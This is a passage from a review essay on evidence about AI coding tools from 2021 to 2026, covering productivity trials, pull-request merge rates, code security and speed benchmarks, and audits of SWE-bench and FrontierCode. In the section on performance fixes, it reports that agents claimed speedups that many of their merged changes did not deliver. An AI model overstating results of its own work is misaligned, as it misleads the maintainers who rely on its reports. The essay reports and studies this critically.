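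The trial compared people who had five years' knowledge of a project with the same people using a model that had none. This is a severe test of whether the tool saves time, but weaker evidence of whether the model could solve the problems. The trial therefore doesn't show that AI tools were useless for serious work in 2025, although it is often cited for that claim. Becker and colleagues mention early evidence that agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on their own could often write the core of a solution in several of these projects, but typically left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules. METR returned to this gap in 2026 by asking maintainers to review agents' work.

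### The follow-up that METR distrusts

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together supplied more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February. With AI, the original developers took 18% less time on tasks (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect. Taken at face value, the original developers' result would be a sharp turnaround from the slowdown of early 2025, although its interval overlaps slightly with the earlier one.

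METR thinks the true savings were probably larger than it measured. By late 2025 more developers were unwilling to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour on tasks of their own choosing. The first trial had paid $150, so the lower rate may also have put people off. Of those who took part, 30–50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One participant avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

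Suppose, for example, that a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. All ten would take 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, a saving of almost half. If the developer holds back the tenth task, the experiment would measure 18 hours in both cases and find no effect.

The measurements had other problems. Some developers didn't finish tasks they had been randomly assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others had trouble reporting how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while the agent ran. METR concluded that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data were only very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

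In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed the published data to see whether the savings were concentrated in particular tasks. The estimated saving was 6% across the whole sample, 12% on tasks where the developer had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. The developer with the largest estimated gain saved 25%. TFD then assumed that half of the relevant tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled those with the largest gains, which raised the overall estimate to about 20%.

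These estimates are rough because TFD tried several cut-offs, chose one that produced a large difference, and did not calculate margins of error. Still, the gap between 12% and 5% is in the direction METR suspected. The adjustment to 20% may also be too small, since tasks like the 20-hour one would have been missing from the data.

### Unfamiliar code and extra pull requests

Unlike METR's experts, the ten undergraduates in *The Effects of GitHub Copilot on Computing Students' Programming Effectiveness* (Shihab, Hundhausen and colleagues, 2025) worked on code they had never seen. They added two similar features to a web application of about 3,800 lines, one without Copilot and one with it. The features were a profile picture selector and a field for entering a distance with a switch for the units. Automated tests checked the results.

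With Copilot the students worked 35% faster and made 50% more progress. They spent less time writing code by hand and searching the web. Every student worked without Copilot first, so some of the gain must come from practice with the application. The features were also quite routine. Students who took Copilot's code in small pieces tended to do better than those who accepted it wholesale. Some students worried that they didn't understand why the suggestions worked.

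This study is far too small to carry the same weight as METR's, but the two results are compatible. Copilot helped people who didn't know the code, while Cursor slowed down people who knew it better than the model did. Becker and colleagues wrote that their results were consistent with large gains on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

The largest study of agents at work is Microsoft's *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026). It followed the company's engineers from January to April 2026 during the rollout of Copilot CLI and Claude Code, Anthropic's equivalent. The engineers already had Copilot's completions, chat and agent mode, so the study measured what the terminal agents added.

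Because the tools were not assigned at random, the researchers estimated what the early adopters would have done without them. They measured how closely the output of engineers who had never used either tool had tracked the adopters' output over the previous 15 months, and used this relationship to predict the adopters' output after the roll-out. The adopters merged 24% more pull requests than predicted, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. When the researchers repeated this with a false start date in October 2025, they found almost no difference, as they should have. The gain did not clearly fade, at 29% in February and 20% in March and April.

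The researchers also compared each engineer's weeks with one another. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used the tools on three days than in weeks when they didn't use them, and 50% more in weeks when they used them on five or more days. This comparison is less convincing than the first, because an engineer with a lot of code to write in a given week will probably both use the tools more and merge more. The first comparison has a related weakness, since people who adopted a new tool in its first week may have been about to have a productive spring anyway. The researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and acknowledge that this may have shaped their interpretation.

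METR's first trial and the Microsoft study may both be right, because METR timed individual tasks while Microsoft counted finished changes. One senior engineer at Microsoft said a coding task often needed five to ten prompts to clarify it and several more to deal with errors, with a wait of 10 to 15 minutes each time. The engineer found this worthwhile because it left time for reviews and meetings. Someone who works this way could take longer on each task and still finish more of them.

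The count of pull requests doesn't show what kind of work the extra ones contained. Some engineers surveyed mentioned "boilerplate plumbing" and repetitive unit tests. Another had split a huge test project into five files, a big but mostly tedious job they would never have attempted before. A third respondent thought the tools suited senior developers "who can break work down into smaller chunks" and then review the results, and doubted that juniors would do as well. GitHub had similarly advised dividing up work in 2021, but into single functions.

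### Which pull requests get merged

Coding agents often label their contributions, so their work is easier to track than code completions, which leave no trace once a programmer accepts them. Robbes and colleagues found that 15–20% of GitHub projects had used coding agents to some extent by late 2025. Researchers have since collected agents' pull requests, most prominently in a dataset called AIDev, and counted how many the maintainers merged.

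In *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026) analysed 7,156 pull requests by five agents in repositories with at least 100 GitHub stars. Most date from the first seven months of 2025. The researchers kept only pull requests that someone had reviewed or commented on and that were no longer open.

| Type of work | Share merged |
|---|---|
| Chores (routine upkeep) | 84.0% |
| Documentation | 82.1% |
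| Build set-up | 72.5% |
| Reorganising existing code | 71.2% |
| New features | 66.1% |
| Bug fixes | 66.0% |
| Tests | 61.5% |
| Performance | 55.4% |

The highest and lowest merge rates in the table favour the boilerplate view. Maintainers merged upkeep and documentation most often, and merged changes to make a program faster, which usually require understanding why it is slow, least often. But they also merged about two-thirds of new features and bug fixes, which would be hard to explain if agents could only produce standard code. Tests were merged less often than features, although GitHub has advertised Copilot's help with tests since 2021.

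Other studies of agents' pull requests found a broadly similar pattern. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found higher acceptance rates for documentation and maintenance than for features and fixes. *On the Adoption of AI Coding Agents in Open-source Android and iOS* (2026) found that Android projects merged every agent pull request that adapted an app to other languages, 88% of those that changed the interface and 75% of bug fixes. They merged features and structural changes less often. In iOS projects, merge rates did not clearly differ by type of work.

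Merge rates for individual tools are much less stable. Copilot's overall rate was 68% according to Pinna and colleagues but 45% in *A Task-Level Evaluation*, so the figure depends heavily on which pull requests researchers count. Merge rates for bug fixes differed more between agents than overall rates differed between types of work. OpenAI's Codex agent (a newer product with the same name as the 2021 model) had 83% of its bug fixes merged, while Cognition's Devin had 46%. Devin's overall rate rose from about 60% to 80% over 32 weeks, even as new features made up a growing share of its work.

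Two studies cited in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) found that maintainers still accepted agents' pull requests less often than people's. One compared pull requests from the same popular repositories. The other compared pull requests that people had made with Claude Code to others by the same people in the same projects. Rejection does not always mean bad code. When researchers examined rejected pull requests by hand, common reasons were that builds or tests had failed, but also that reviewers had abandoned the requests or that they duplicated other work.

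A high merge rate may also mean that nobody reviewed the changes closely. Pinna and colleagues suggest that maintainers may apply looser standards to documentation. *Who Writes the Docs in SE 3.0?* (2026) found that agents had written 1,478 of the 1,997 documentation pull requests it examined. It also found that people often changed little afterwards, and in about a third of cases deleted nothing from the files the agent had added to. The documentation may have been good, but tests don't catch errors in it.

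Maintainers can merge code without thoroughly evaluating it, and performance work shows this most clearly. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,262 attempts by six agents to make programs faster. Maintainers merged 57% of those they had decided on. In one example, Devin found that a function in the scheduling program Cal.com took about six seconds to list free appointments because it ran one loop inside another. Devin replaced the inner loop with a look-up, reported that the time had fallen to about 70 milliseconds, and added a speed test. A maintainer tightened the test, another approved the change, and it was merged 1.1 hours after Devin opened it, though nobody reported repeating the measurement.

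The repository's history with agents best predicted whether a fix was merged. Maintainers who had merged few of the other pull requests from agents accepted 33% of the performance fixes, while those who had merged most of them accepted 84%. Including a test made no difference. Qi and colleagues then ran 30 of the merged fixes. Eighteen delivered the improvement the agent had claimed, three fell short of it, and nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed what the program did with inputs that no test covered, the same kind of mistake as turning O'Brien into O'brien.

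## 2021 to 2026: whether the code is secure and fast

Agents find many of their mistakes by running tests, but a project's tests seldom cover security or speed. People who ask for code seldom mention them either. Someone who asks for "a function that finds a user by email address" assumes, without saying so, that strangers won't be able to read the whole list of users and that the search won't take a minute.

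Here are two Python functions that meet the request:

```python
def find_user_unsafe(db, email):
    query = f"SELECT * FROM users WHERE email = '{email}'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()

def find_user_safe(db, email):
    query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE email = ?"
    return db.execute(query, (email,)).fetchall()
```

Both send a query in SQL, the language that most databases use. The unsafe function pastes the address into the text of the query. If a visitor types `' OR '1'='1` into the website's email box, the database receives this:

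```sql
SELECT * FROM users WHERE email = '' OR '1'='1'
```

Since `'1'` always equals `'1'`, the database returns every user. Programmers call this attack SQL injection. The safe function sends the address separately from the query, so the database looks for a user whose address is that exact text and finds nobody.

A test that looks up `ana@example.com` passes with either function. Ordinary tests check that expected input gives the right result, but security depends on how the code handles input an attacker chooses. Slow code can pass too, because a test database might hold only five users.

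### How often early completions were unsafe

In August 2021, two months after the preview began, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, tested how often Copilot wrote flaws like this one. They used the annual list of the 25 most dangerous types of flaw from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue. For each of 18 types, they wrote three unfinished programs that a careless programmer might easily complete unsafely. They asked Copilot for up to 25 completions of each program and checked the results by hand or with CodeQL, GitHub's tool for finding known flaws. They checked each program only for the flaw it was designed around, and did not check whether the code worked.

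Copilot produced 1,084 usable programs in this experiment, and 44% had the flaw. Its top suggestion was vulnerable in 24 of the 54 scenarios. In C, where programmers manage memory themselves, 50% of programs were vulnerable, compared with 38% in Python. On three database tasks, 33 of 57 programs allowed SQL injection. Further scenarios varied the wording of one database task or asked for hardware designs. Across all 89 scenarios, about 40% of 1,689 programs were vulnerable.

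The 40% applies only to situations Pearce and colleagues chose because a flaw was likely, though people often quote it as if it covered everything Copilot wrote. They also counted risky code whether or not anyone could exploit it. In one scenario Copilot converted three random numbers to text and stored each in a space of 32 characters. Since some numbers of that type need 47 characters, they marked the code as vulnerable. But the numbers came from C's `rand` function, which on Linux never exceeds about 2.1 billion, so the text would fit. In other cases their rules favoured Copilot. If it built an unsafe query but stopped before sending it to the database, they counted the code as safe.

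The surrounding code strongly affected how secure the new code was. When Pearce and colleagues asked for code to check whether a user was a moderator, 11 of 22 programs had a password or similar secret written into them. When they repeated the request in a file that already loaded its database password from the computer's settings, as good practice recommends, only 1 of 22 did. Their explanation was similar to the one Chen and colleagues gave for why Codex wrote buggier code after buggy examples.

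*Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot Generated Code* (2023) repeated part of the experiment with a newer version of Copilot. The share of insecure suggestions fell from 36.5% to 27.3%, according to a summary in *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024).

None of these figures shows whether people would have done better. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, 2022) gave people security-related programming tasks and let some of them use an AI assistant. Those with the assistant wrote significantly less secure code and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. This combination is a problem because users have to catch the assistant's errors.

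Other comparisons were more favorable to the tools. Sandoval and colleagues asked 58 students to write a linked list, a basic data structure, in C. Those with an assistant introduced only about 10% more security bugs, too small a difference to be conclusive. Asare and colleagues put Copilot in situations where human developers had introduced known flaws, and in most of them it did better than the humans. This comparison favors Copilot because it included only cases where the humans had made a mistake.

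### Working and secure at the same time

A test that looks only for security flaws can reward a program that does nothing, so researchers began to count a task as solved only if the program both worked and withstood attack. BaxBench, an early benchmark of this kind, has 392 tasks, each requiring a complete backend, the part of a web application that runs on the server. It tests whether the program works and then attacks it.

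Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, applied the idea to agents working in existing projects. *Vibe coding* means describing what a program should do and accepting the code with little or no review. Their benchmark, SusVibes, has 186 tasks from open-source Python projects. For each task, they found a change that had fixed a security flaw, went back to the version before it, and removed the whole feature that contained the flaw. An agent then had to write the feature from a description that did not mention the security risk. They tested the agent's code with the project's ordinary tests and the tests the maintainers had added when they fixed the flaw.

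SWE-agent running Claude 4 Sonnet produced the most working solutions, passing the ordinary tests on 57% of the tasks. Only 11.8% of its solutions both worked and were secure, so about four out of five working solutions were insecure. One task was to write the Django function that checks a password when someone logs in. If an account has no usable password, the safe version runs a dummy calculation that takes about as long as a real check. The agent's version returned the right answer immediately, so an attacker who timed the replies could find out which usernames existed.

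Human programmers originally wrote each of these features with a security flaw, so the human score on SusVibes is zero by design. The benchmark measures how often agents repeat mistakes that people have made. It can't show whether agents' code is less secure than people's in general, because it leaves out the features that people wrote safely the first time.

Endor Labs, which sells software security tools, maintains a leaderboard based on an extended version of SusVibes. The company tells every agent to follow security best practices, without naming the flaw. The table's last column is the third column divided by the second.

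| Model and agent | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 in Claude Code | 45.3% | 6.1% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 78.2% | 10.6% | 14% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 67.6% | 20.1% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

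Endor Labs tested the first two models in February and March 2026 and published the results for Fable 5.1 and Astra in September. Opus 4.6 wrote far more working code than Sonnet 4, but its working code was no more likely to be secure. Later models roughly tripled the share of working code that was secure. Since the instructions stayed general, the improvement came mostly from the models and the software around them. Even so, well over half of the best agents' working solutions had a flaw that somebody had already found and fixed in public.

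Because the fixes are public, a model may have memorised them, so Endor Labs discards solutions it judges memorised. Without this rule, Opus 5 would have scored 46.4% for working and secure code (Compagna, 2026, *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*). Fable 5.1 lost only four points under the rule, and Astra lost none (Compagna, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra on Codex*).

Some of Fable 5.1's solutions look like real problem solving. In one task, it had to rebuild a feature of Home Assistant, a program for controlling household devices, that made the error log available at a fixed web address. The original feature had let anyone on the same network read the log. Before writing anything, Fable 5.1 read how the program served files and found that files served in the usual way skipped the login check, so it wrote a page that required a login. Nobody had told it that the log was sensitive, and it was the only agent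 on the leaderboard to get the task right.

The newest benchmark, LSCBench, gives a less favourable picture, partly because its tasks never mention security. Wu, Ge and colleagues (*Last Secure Code Benchmark*, 2026) made three tasks from each of 150 real vulnerabilities: write one function, write a whole file, or rebuild a larger part of the project. They favoured vulnerabilities whose fixes had changed many lines and files. The six agents they tested in October 2026 produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the 450 tasks, but code that was both working and secure for only 16.4% to 25.1%. Claude Fable 5 came top. Its successor, Fable 5.1, scored almost twice as high as Fable 5 on Endor Labs' leaderboard, so the best current agents would probably do better on LSCBench too.

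Wu, Ge and colleagues also found that agents that took more steps did not write more secure code. This makes sense, because testing whether a login page works won't reveal that it leaks usernames. Agents almost never avoided flaws that depended on an unstated policy, such as who may see which records, though a newcomer to the project might not know the policy either.

All of these scores are probably too high, since a program that withstands the attacks in a test may be vulnerable to others. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) describes a system in which a language model writes the attacks. On BaxBench's 28 scenarios, its attacks flagged more programs as insecure than the human-written ones did. In 11 scenarios, it tested for the same flaw as BaxBench but more thoroughly, for example by trying more methods of attack.

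### Asking for security

If agents write insecure code because nobody mentions security, then mentioning it should help. Zhao and colleagues had already given their agents a general reminder, so they tried two stronger measures with SWE-agent and Claude 4 Sonnet:

| Instruction | Works | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|
| General reminder about security | 57.0% | 11.8% |
| Choose the likely types of flaw from a list, then write the code | 50.0% | 14.5% |
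| Avoid this particular type of flaw, named in the request | 55.4% | 15.1% |

Even naming the flaw added only about three points. When the agent chose from the list, it picked an average of seven types of flaw per task, although a typical task involved only one, and it still often missed the right one. Some insecure solutions became secure, but some secure ones stopped working, perhaps because the agent focused on the dangers and neglected the rest of the task.

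More detailed instructions seem to work better, at least for small new programs. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) covers several runs of 28 BaxBench tasks each. In one run, the instructions didn't mention security, and 26 programs worked, 17 of which withstood the attacks. In another, an agent received written security requirements, and 19 programs worked, 16 of which withstood the attacks. The secure share of working programs rose from 65% to 84%, though the comparison is rough because the runs used different web frameworks. As in SusVibes, fewer programs worked. Someone also has to write good requirements first.

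Instructions also compete with the code an agent finds in the project. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (November 2026), Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues gave agents the same task in two copies of a project that differed only in how secure some similar code was. In 20 pairs of tasks from large C and C++ projects, for example, one copy might check that a position was inside a list before reading it, while the other omitted the check. The agent had to write code elsewhere in the project that needed the same check.

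Agents wrote secure code less often in the insecure copies, by an average of 35.4 percentage points. All five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, showed the effect. It was much smaller when agents wrote a new web backend next to unrelated ones. Insecure code in those backends lowered the share of programs that both worked and were secure by 3.4% on average. Telling agents to follow the existing style made them copy more flaws. Warning them about the existing code, or about security in general, reduced the copying but did not stop it.

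Models have improved greatly since Copilot wrote passwords into code that gave it no better example to follow, but they can still copy bad practices from the code around them. Programmers usually want an assistant to follow a project's conventions, and maintainers complain when agents don't. To follow good conventions and reject bad ones, an agent has to judge the code it reads, not just imitate it.

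### Fast code

In *Measuring the Runtime Performance of C++ Code Written by Humans*, Erhabor, Udayashankar and colleagues ran a controlled comparison of how fast code runs when people write it with and without Copilot. They recruited 32 people with experience of systems programming, which deals closely with hardware and operating systems. Each person solved two C++ problems, one with Copilot and one without, and had up to half an hour for each. Both problems had slow and fast correct solutions, and the instructions did not prescribe a method.

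In the input/output problem, participants had to read a long list of records from three large files. The obvious program takes the requests in the order they arrive, which makes the computer jump back and forth within the files. The fast program sorts them first, so that it reads each file from beginning to end. In Python, the difference would be one line:

```python
# Obvious version
for request in requests:
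    read_record(request)

# Fast version
for request in sorted(requests, key=lambda r: (r.file, r.position)):
    read_record(request)
```

Both versions read the same records, so both pass any test of the result. Erhabor and colleagues' own best solution, which sorted the requests and opened each file only once, took 5.2 seconds. Solutions written with Copilot averaged 34.9 seconds, and those written without it averaged 26.0.

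Erhabor and colleagues described the unaided solutions as 26% faster on the input/output problem and 15% faster on the other, in which several parts of a program changed a long list at the same time. The medians on the input/output problem were almost identical, though, at 34.9 seconds with Copilot and 34.5 without, because the typical unaided programmer also wrote the slow version. The averages differed because a few people, probably three or four of the twelve whose unaided programs worked, thought of sorting. One of their programs ran faster than the researchers' best solution. With Copilot, 15 of 16 people wrote the simplest version, mostly by accepting its suggestions unedited, and stopped once the checks passed.

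The statistical evidence is weaker than it appears because Erhabor and colleagues ran every program 32 times and treated each run as a separate observation. Their test therefore counted hundreds of measurements from about 28 programs per problem. A few strong programmers landing in one group by chance could explain much of the gap. All 16 input/output programs written with Copilot were correct, against 12 of the 16 written without it.

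Copilot could write fast code when a participant supplied the idea. In the concurrency problem, the slow approach gives neighbouring items to different threads, the parts of a program that run at the same time. Processors handle memory in small blocks, so threads that change items in the same block slow each other down. Giving each thread its own stretch of the list avoids this. When participants wrote a comment about dividing the list into chunks, Copilot tended to suggest the fast version, and 9 of the 14 correct solutions written with Copilot avoided the slowdown.

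Unlike Copilot's completions, an agent that is asked for speed can time the program before and after each change, though it has no such simple way to measure security. Several benchmarks, including GSO, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency, now test whether agents can make real projects faster. SWE-fficiency has 498 tasks from nine data science and scientific computing projects, and scores each agent against a human expert's speed-up. Agents averaged less than 0.23 times the expert's speed-up, according to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on the quality of generated code. If the expert had made a program ten times as fast, an agent at that level would have made it a little over twice as fast.

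That figure comes from the benchmark's original paper, which tested models from before GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1. The standard is also demanding, because the benchmark compares agents with an expert's successful optimisation, not an ordinary programmer's attempt. Agents in that test had trouble making code faster even when that was the whole task. Similarly, when Qi and colleagues ran agents' merged performance fixes, many fell short of the agents' claims.

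### Missing knowledge or missing initiative

A model may write slow or insecure code because it can't write better code, or only because the prompt didn't ask for it. *NoFunEval* (Singhal, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether 27 language models could make working code faster, safer or easier to maintain, or reduce its memory use. Every request named the goal, and some also included hints about how to reach it, such as which library to use or which part of the code to change.

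Hints helped the models a great deal. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo made programs 1.3 times as fast on average when simply asked to speed them up, and 1.8 times as fast with its best set of hints. GPT-4's changes to make Android apps respond faster scored 14 out of 100 for similarity to the developers' own changes when it was given only the goal, and 36 when it was also given hints. Similarity is a crude measure, as Chen and colleagues had found. On security, GPT-3.5 Turbo improved most when shown an example of a repair, which raised its score from 39 to 56.

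The models of 2024 therefore lacked some of the necessary knowledge, or at least could not retrieve it when needed. They could often write the improved code once told which technique to use, as Copilot did in the concurrency problem, but they were poor at working out the technique themselves. They were also surprisingly bad at judging code. Many could repair a buggy function but could not reliably tell it from the correct version when shown both.

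By late 2026, Sun and colleagues had found that in most cases agents could recognise the security flaws in their code but had not looked for them while writing it. When shown the vulnerable code they had just written and asked to look for bugs, the agents identified the flaw 69.9% of the time. When asked instead why they had written it that way, they pointed to similar code elsewhere in the project in 76.5% of their answers.

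This suggests that a simple improvement would be to have an agent review its code for security in a separate step after writing it, though it would still miss about three flaws in ten. Sun and colleagues also tested the agents only on code known to be vulnerable, so their figure doesn't measure how often the same agents would raise false alarms about secure code. That rate matters because programmers who get many false alarms soon stop reading them.

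## 2026: whether maintainers would accept the code

Besides security and speed, maintainers want a change to follow the project's conventions, leave unrelated code alone, and keep the code easy to modify later. SWE-bench checks almost none of this because it only runs a project's tests. In 2026 several groups tried to measure acceptance more directly by having maintainers review agents' changes or write down what they would refuse to merge.

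### Passing the tests and getting merged

In March 2026 METR published a study in which four maintainers reviewed agents' solutions to SWE-bench Verified tasks as if they were ordinary pull requests. Two work on scikit-learn, a machine learning library, one on Sphinx, which generates documentation, and one on pytest, a testing tool. They reviewed 296 AI pull requests covering 95 tasks, and nearly all of the pull requests had passed the benchmark's tests. The five models that wrote them ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR did not tell the maintainers which pull requests came from AI.

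Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so they would reject some changes no matter who wrote them. To measure how many, METR mixed in 47 human-written changes for the same tasks that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted rate of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The adjusted acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test score.

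The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some changes worked but were wordy or ignored the project's standards. Others broke something elsewhere in the project, or did not properly fix the reported problem even though every test passed. The reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing changes also had functional faults. Claude Opus 4 failed fewer tests than 3.7 Sonnet, but many of the extra passing changes had poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models.

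These reasons for rejection matter differently for the question of boilerplate. A model that fixes a problem with wordy code that ignores the house style must still have found the cause. A change that passes the tests without solving the problem is a failure that the tests missed.

METR did not conclude that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code, and it thought better prompting could resolve many of the complaints about quality. Each agent had one attempt and could not respond to comments, whereas human contributors normally revise a pull request after review. The human changes also had an advantage because they were the final merged versions, after any review. But METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which helped the agents. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is more than a year older than the models of late 2026.

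Pinna and colleagues found that maintainers of real projects merged about two-thirds of agents' pull requests for features and bug fixes in 2025, a higher rate than METR's. But people chose which tasks to give those agents, and the pull requests could be revised before the final decision.

METR found that adjusted acceptance rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, which would mean the gap was widening, but it considers this weak evidence. When only the leading model at each date is counted, the difference shrinks to about 4 points, with a margin of error several times that size.

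### Two benchmarks that OpenAI gave up on

A month before METR's review, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, which it had helped to create. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the tasks.

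The most common fault was a test that required a detail the description never mentioned. In one task, a user asks for pyreverse, a program that draws diagrams of Python code, to use the types declared in that code. The original fix included a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the tests load by name, so a solution that calls its helper `read_type` fails before any check runs. In another task, the original change fixed three problems with one mathematical function. The description mentions only the last, but the tests cover all three.

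If 59.4% of the 138 audited tasks were faulty, that is 82 tasks, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, compared with Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5–10%. A model that failed all 82 and solved every other task would score about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%. OpenAI examined only tasks that o3 kept failing, so the audit could find tests that were too strict but would mostly have missed tests that were too lenient.

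The second problem was contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible to solve fairly. One required an option called `edit_only`, which the task description does not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added an option of that name in about version 4.1. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions. Given only a task's ID, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the fix, which changed the end of a text pattern from `$` to `\Z` so that a username could no longer end with a line break.

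Unfair tests lowered scores and memorised answers raised them, sometimes on the same task. OpenAI concluded that further gains mostly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

SWE-Bench Pro has longer tasks, 731 of them public. The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI later audited this benchmark too, and described the audit in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher then investigated each one, and five software engineers separately reviewed it. The agents found 200 broken tasks and the engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and stopped recommending it.

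Some of the faults in SWE-Bench Pro made the models look better than they are. Where tests covered too little of the requested feature, an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers chose this as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the AI agents in 4.1%. Strict tests and vague descriptions have the opposite effect, and people often cite such audits to argue that the models are better than their scores.

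The broken tasks seem to have done more than lower scores. If all of them had rejected every good solution, no model could have scored above about 70%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Lenient tests, lucky guesses about unstated requirements and memorised answers could each explain some of those passes.

### FrontierCode

OpenAI hoped that experienced developers would write new benchmarks specifically for testing models. Cognition, the company behind the Devin agent, had built FrontierCode this way. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote its 150 tasks and spent more than 40 hours on each. They also wrote the criteria for judging solutions, which are meant to capture what they would check in a real review.

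Some criteria are *blockers*, meaning that a maintainer would not merge a change that failed them. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets. For example, if a task's blockers are worth 70 points out of 100, readable code 20 and good names 10, a change that fails only on readability scores 80%. If editing an unrelated file is a blocker, a change that does so scores zero even if it is otherwise perfect.

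The grading includes checks that SWE-bench lacks. The agent's own tests must fail on the old code, because a test that passes before the fix doesn't detect the fault. Automatic checks limit which files may change and by how much. If a correct solution uses different names from the original, a language model adapts the tests to fit, which deals with cases like `get_annotation`. Another language model judges qualities such as readability, so part of the score depends on how well that model judges code. Each task's author tested the criteria by trying to pass with a deliberately incomplete solution, then checking that a valid but unusual one was not rejected.

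One example shows how exacting the maintainers could be. A C++ program printed warnings in many places, and the task was to replace these with a new function, `LOG_WARNING`, that adds the word "warning" and sends the message to the error output. Some messages run over several lines. The maintainer required the first of these versions, and Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote the second (the messages here are invented):

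```cpp
// Required
LOG_WARNING() << "This deletes the identifiers.\n"
              << "Other files may need them.\n";

// Written by Claude Opus 4.8
LOG_WARNING() << "This deletes the identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "Other files may need them.\n";
```

Both versions print the same text, since `std::cerr` is the error output. But if somebody later changed `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, the second version would put half the message in the file and half on the screen. No test of the program's current behaviour could tell the versions apart, and the criterion was a blocker.

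When FrontierCode was released in June 2026, Opus 4.8 had the best score on Diamond, the 50 hardest tasks, with 13.4%. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 4.7%. Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, so its score depended heavily on the choice of tasks. Claude Fable 5, released the same month, scored 29.3%, compared with 13.4% for Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

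The share of solutions that clear every blocker is at least as high as the score, and usually higher, because these solutions still lose points for lesser faults. A score of 13.4% is therefore not the share of changes that a maintainer would merge.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), introduced on 27 October, is harder than version 1.1. Its reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines on average, and its tasks have 43% more blockers. The tasks also cover security fixes and performance work. Each model in the table ran at the effort setting that gave it the best score.

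| Model | Version 1.1 | Points lost | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 9.1 | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 10.5 | 42.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 19.0 | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 21.2 | 26.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 24.6 | 19.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 26.5 | 17.7% |

The change of version alone thus lowered some models' scores far more than others', so the rise from 13.4% in June to 45.5% in October does not show that ability tripled. The June figure comes from the 50 hardest tasks of the first version, and version 2.0 has different tasks and stricter criteria. Version 1.1 also differs from the original because it gives zero to runs that looked up the solution online, as Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains. The rise from 13.4% to 29.3% between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is a fairer measure of progress, and it took one model release.

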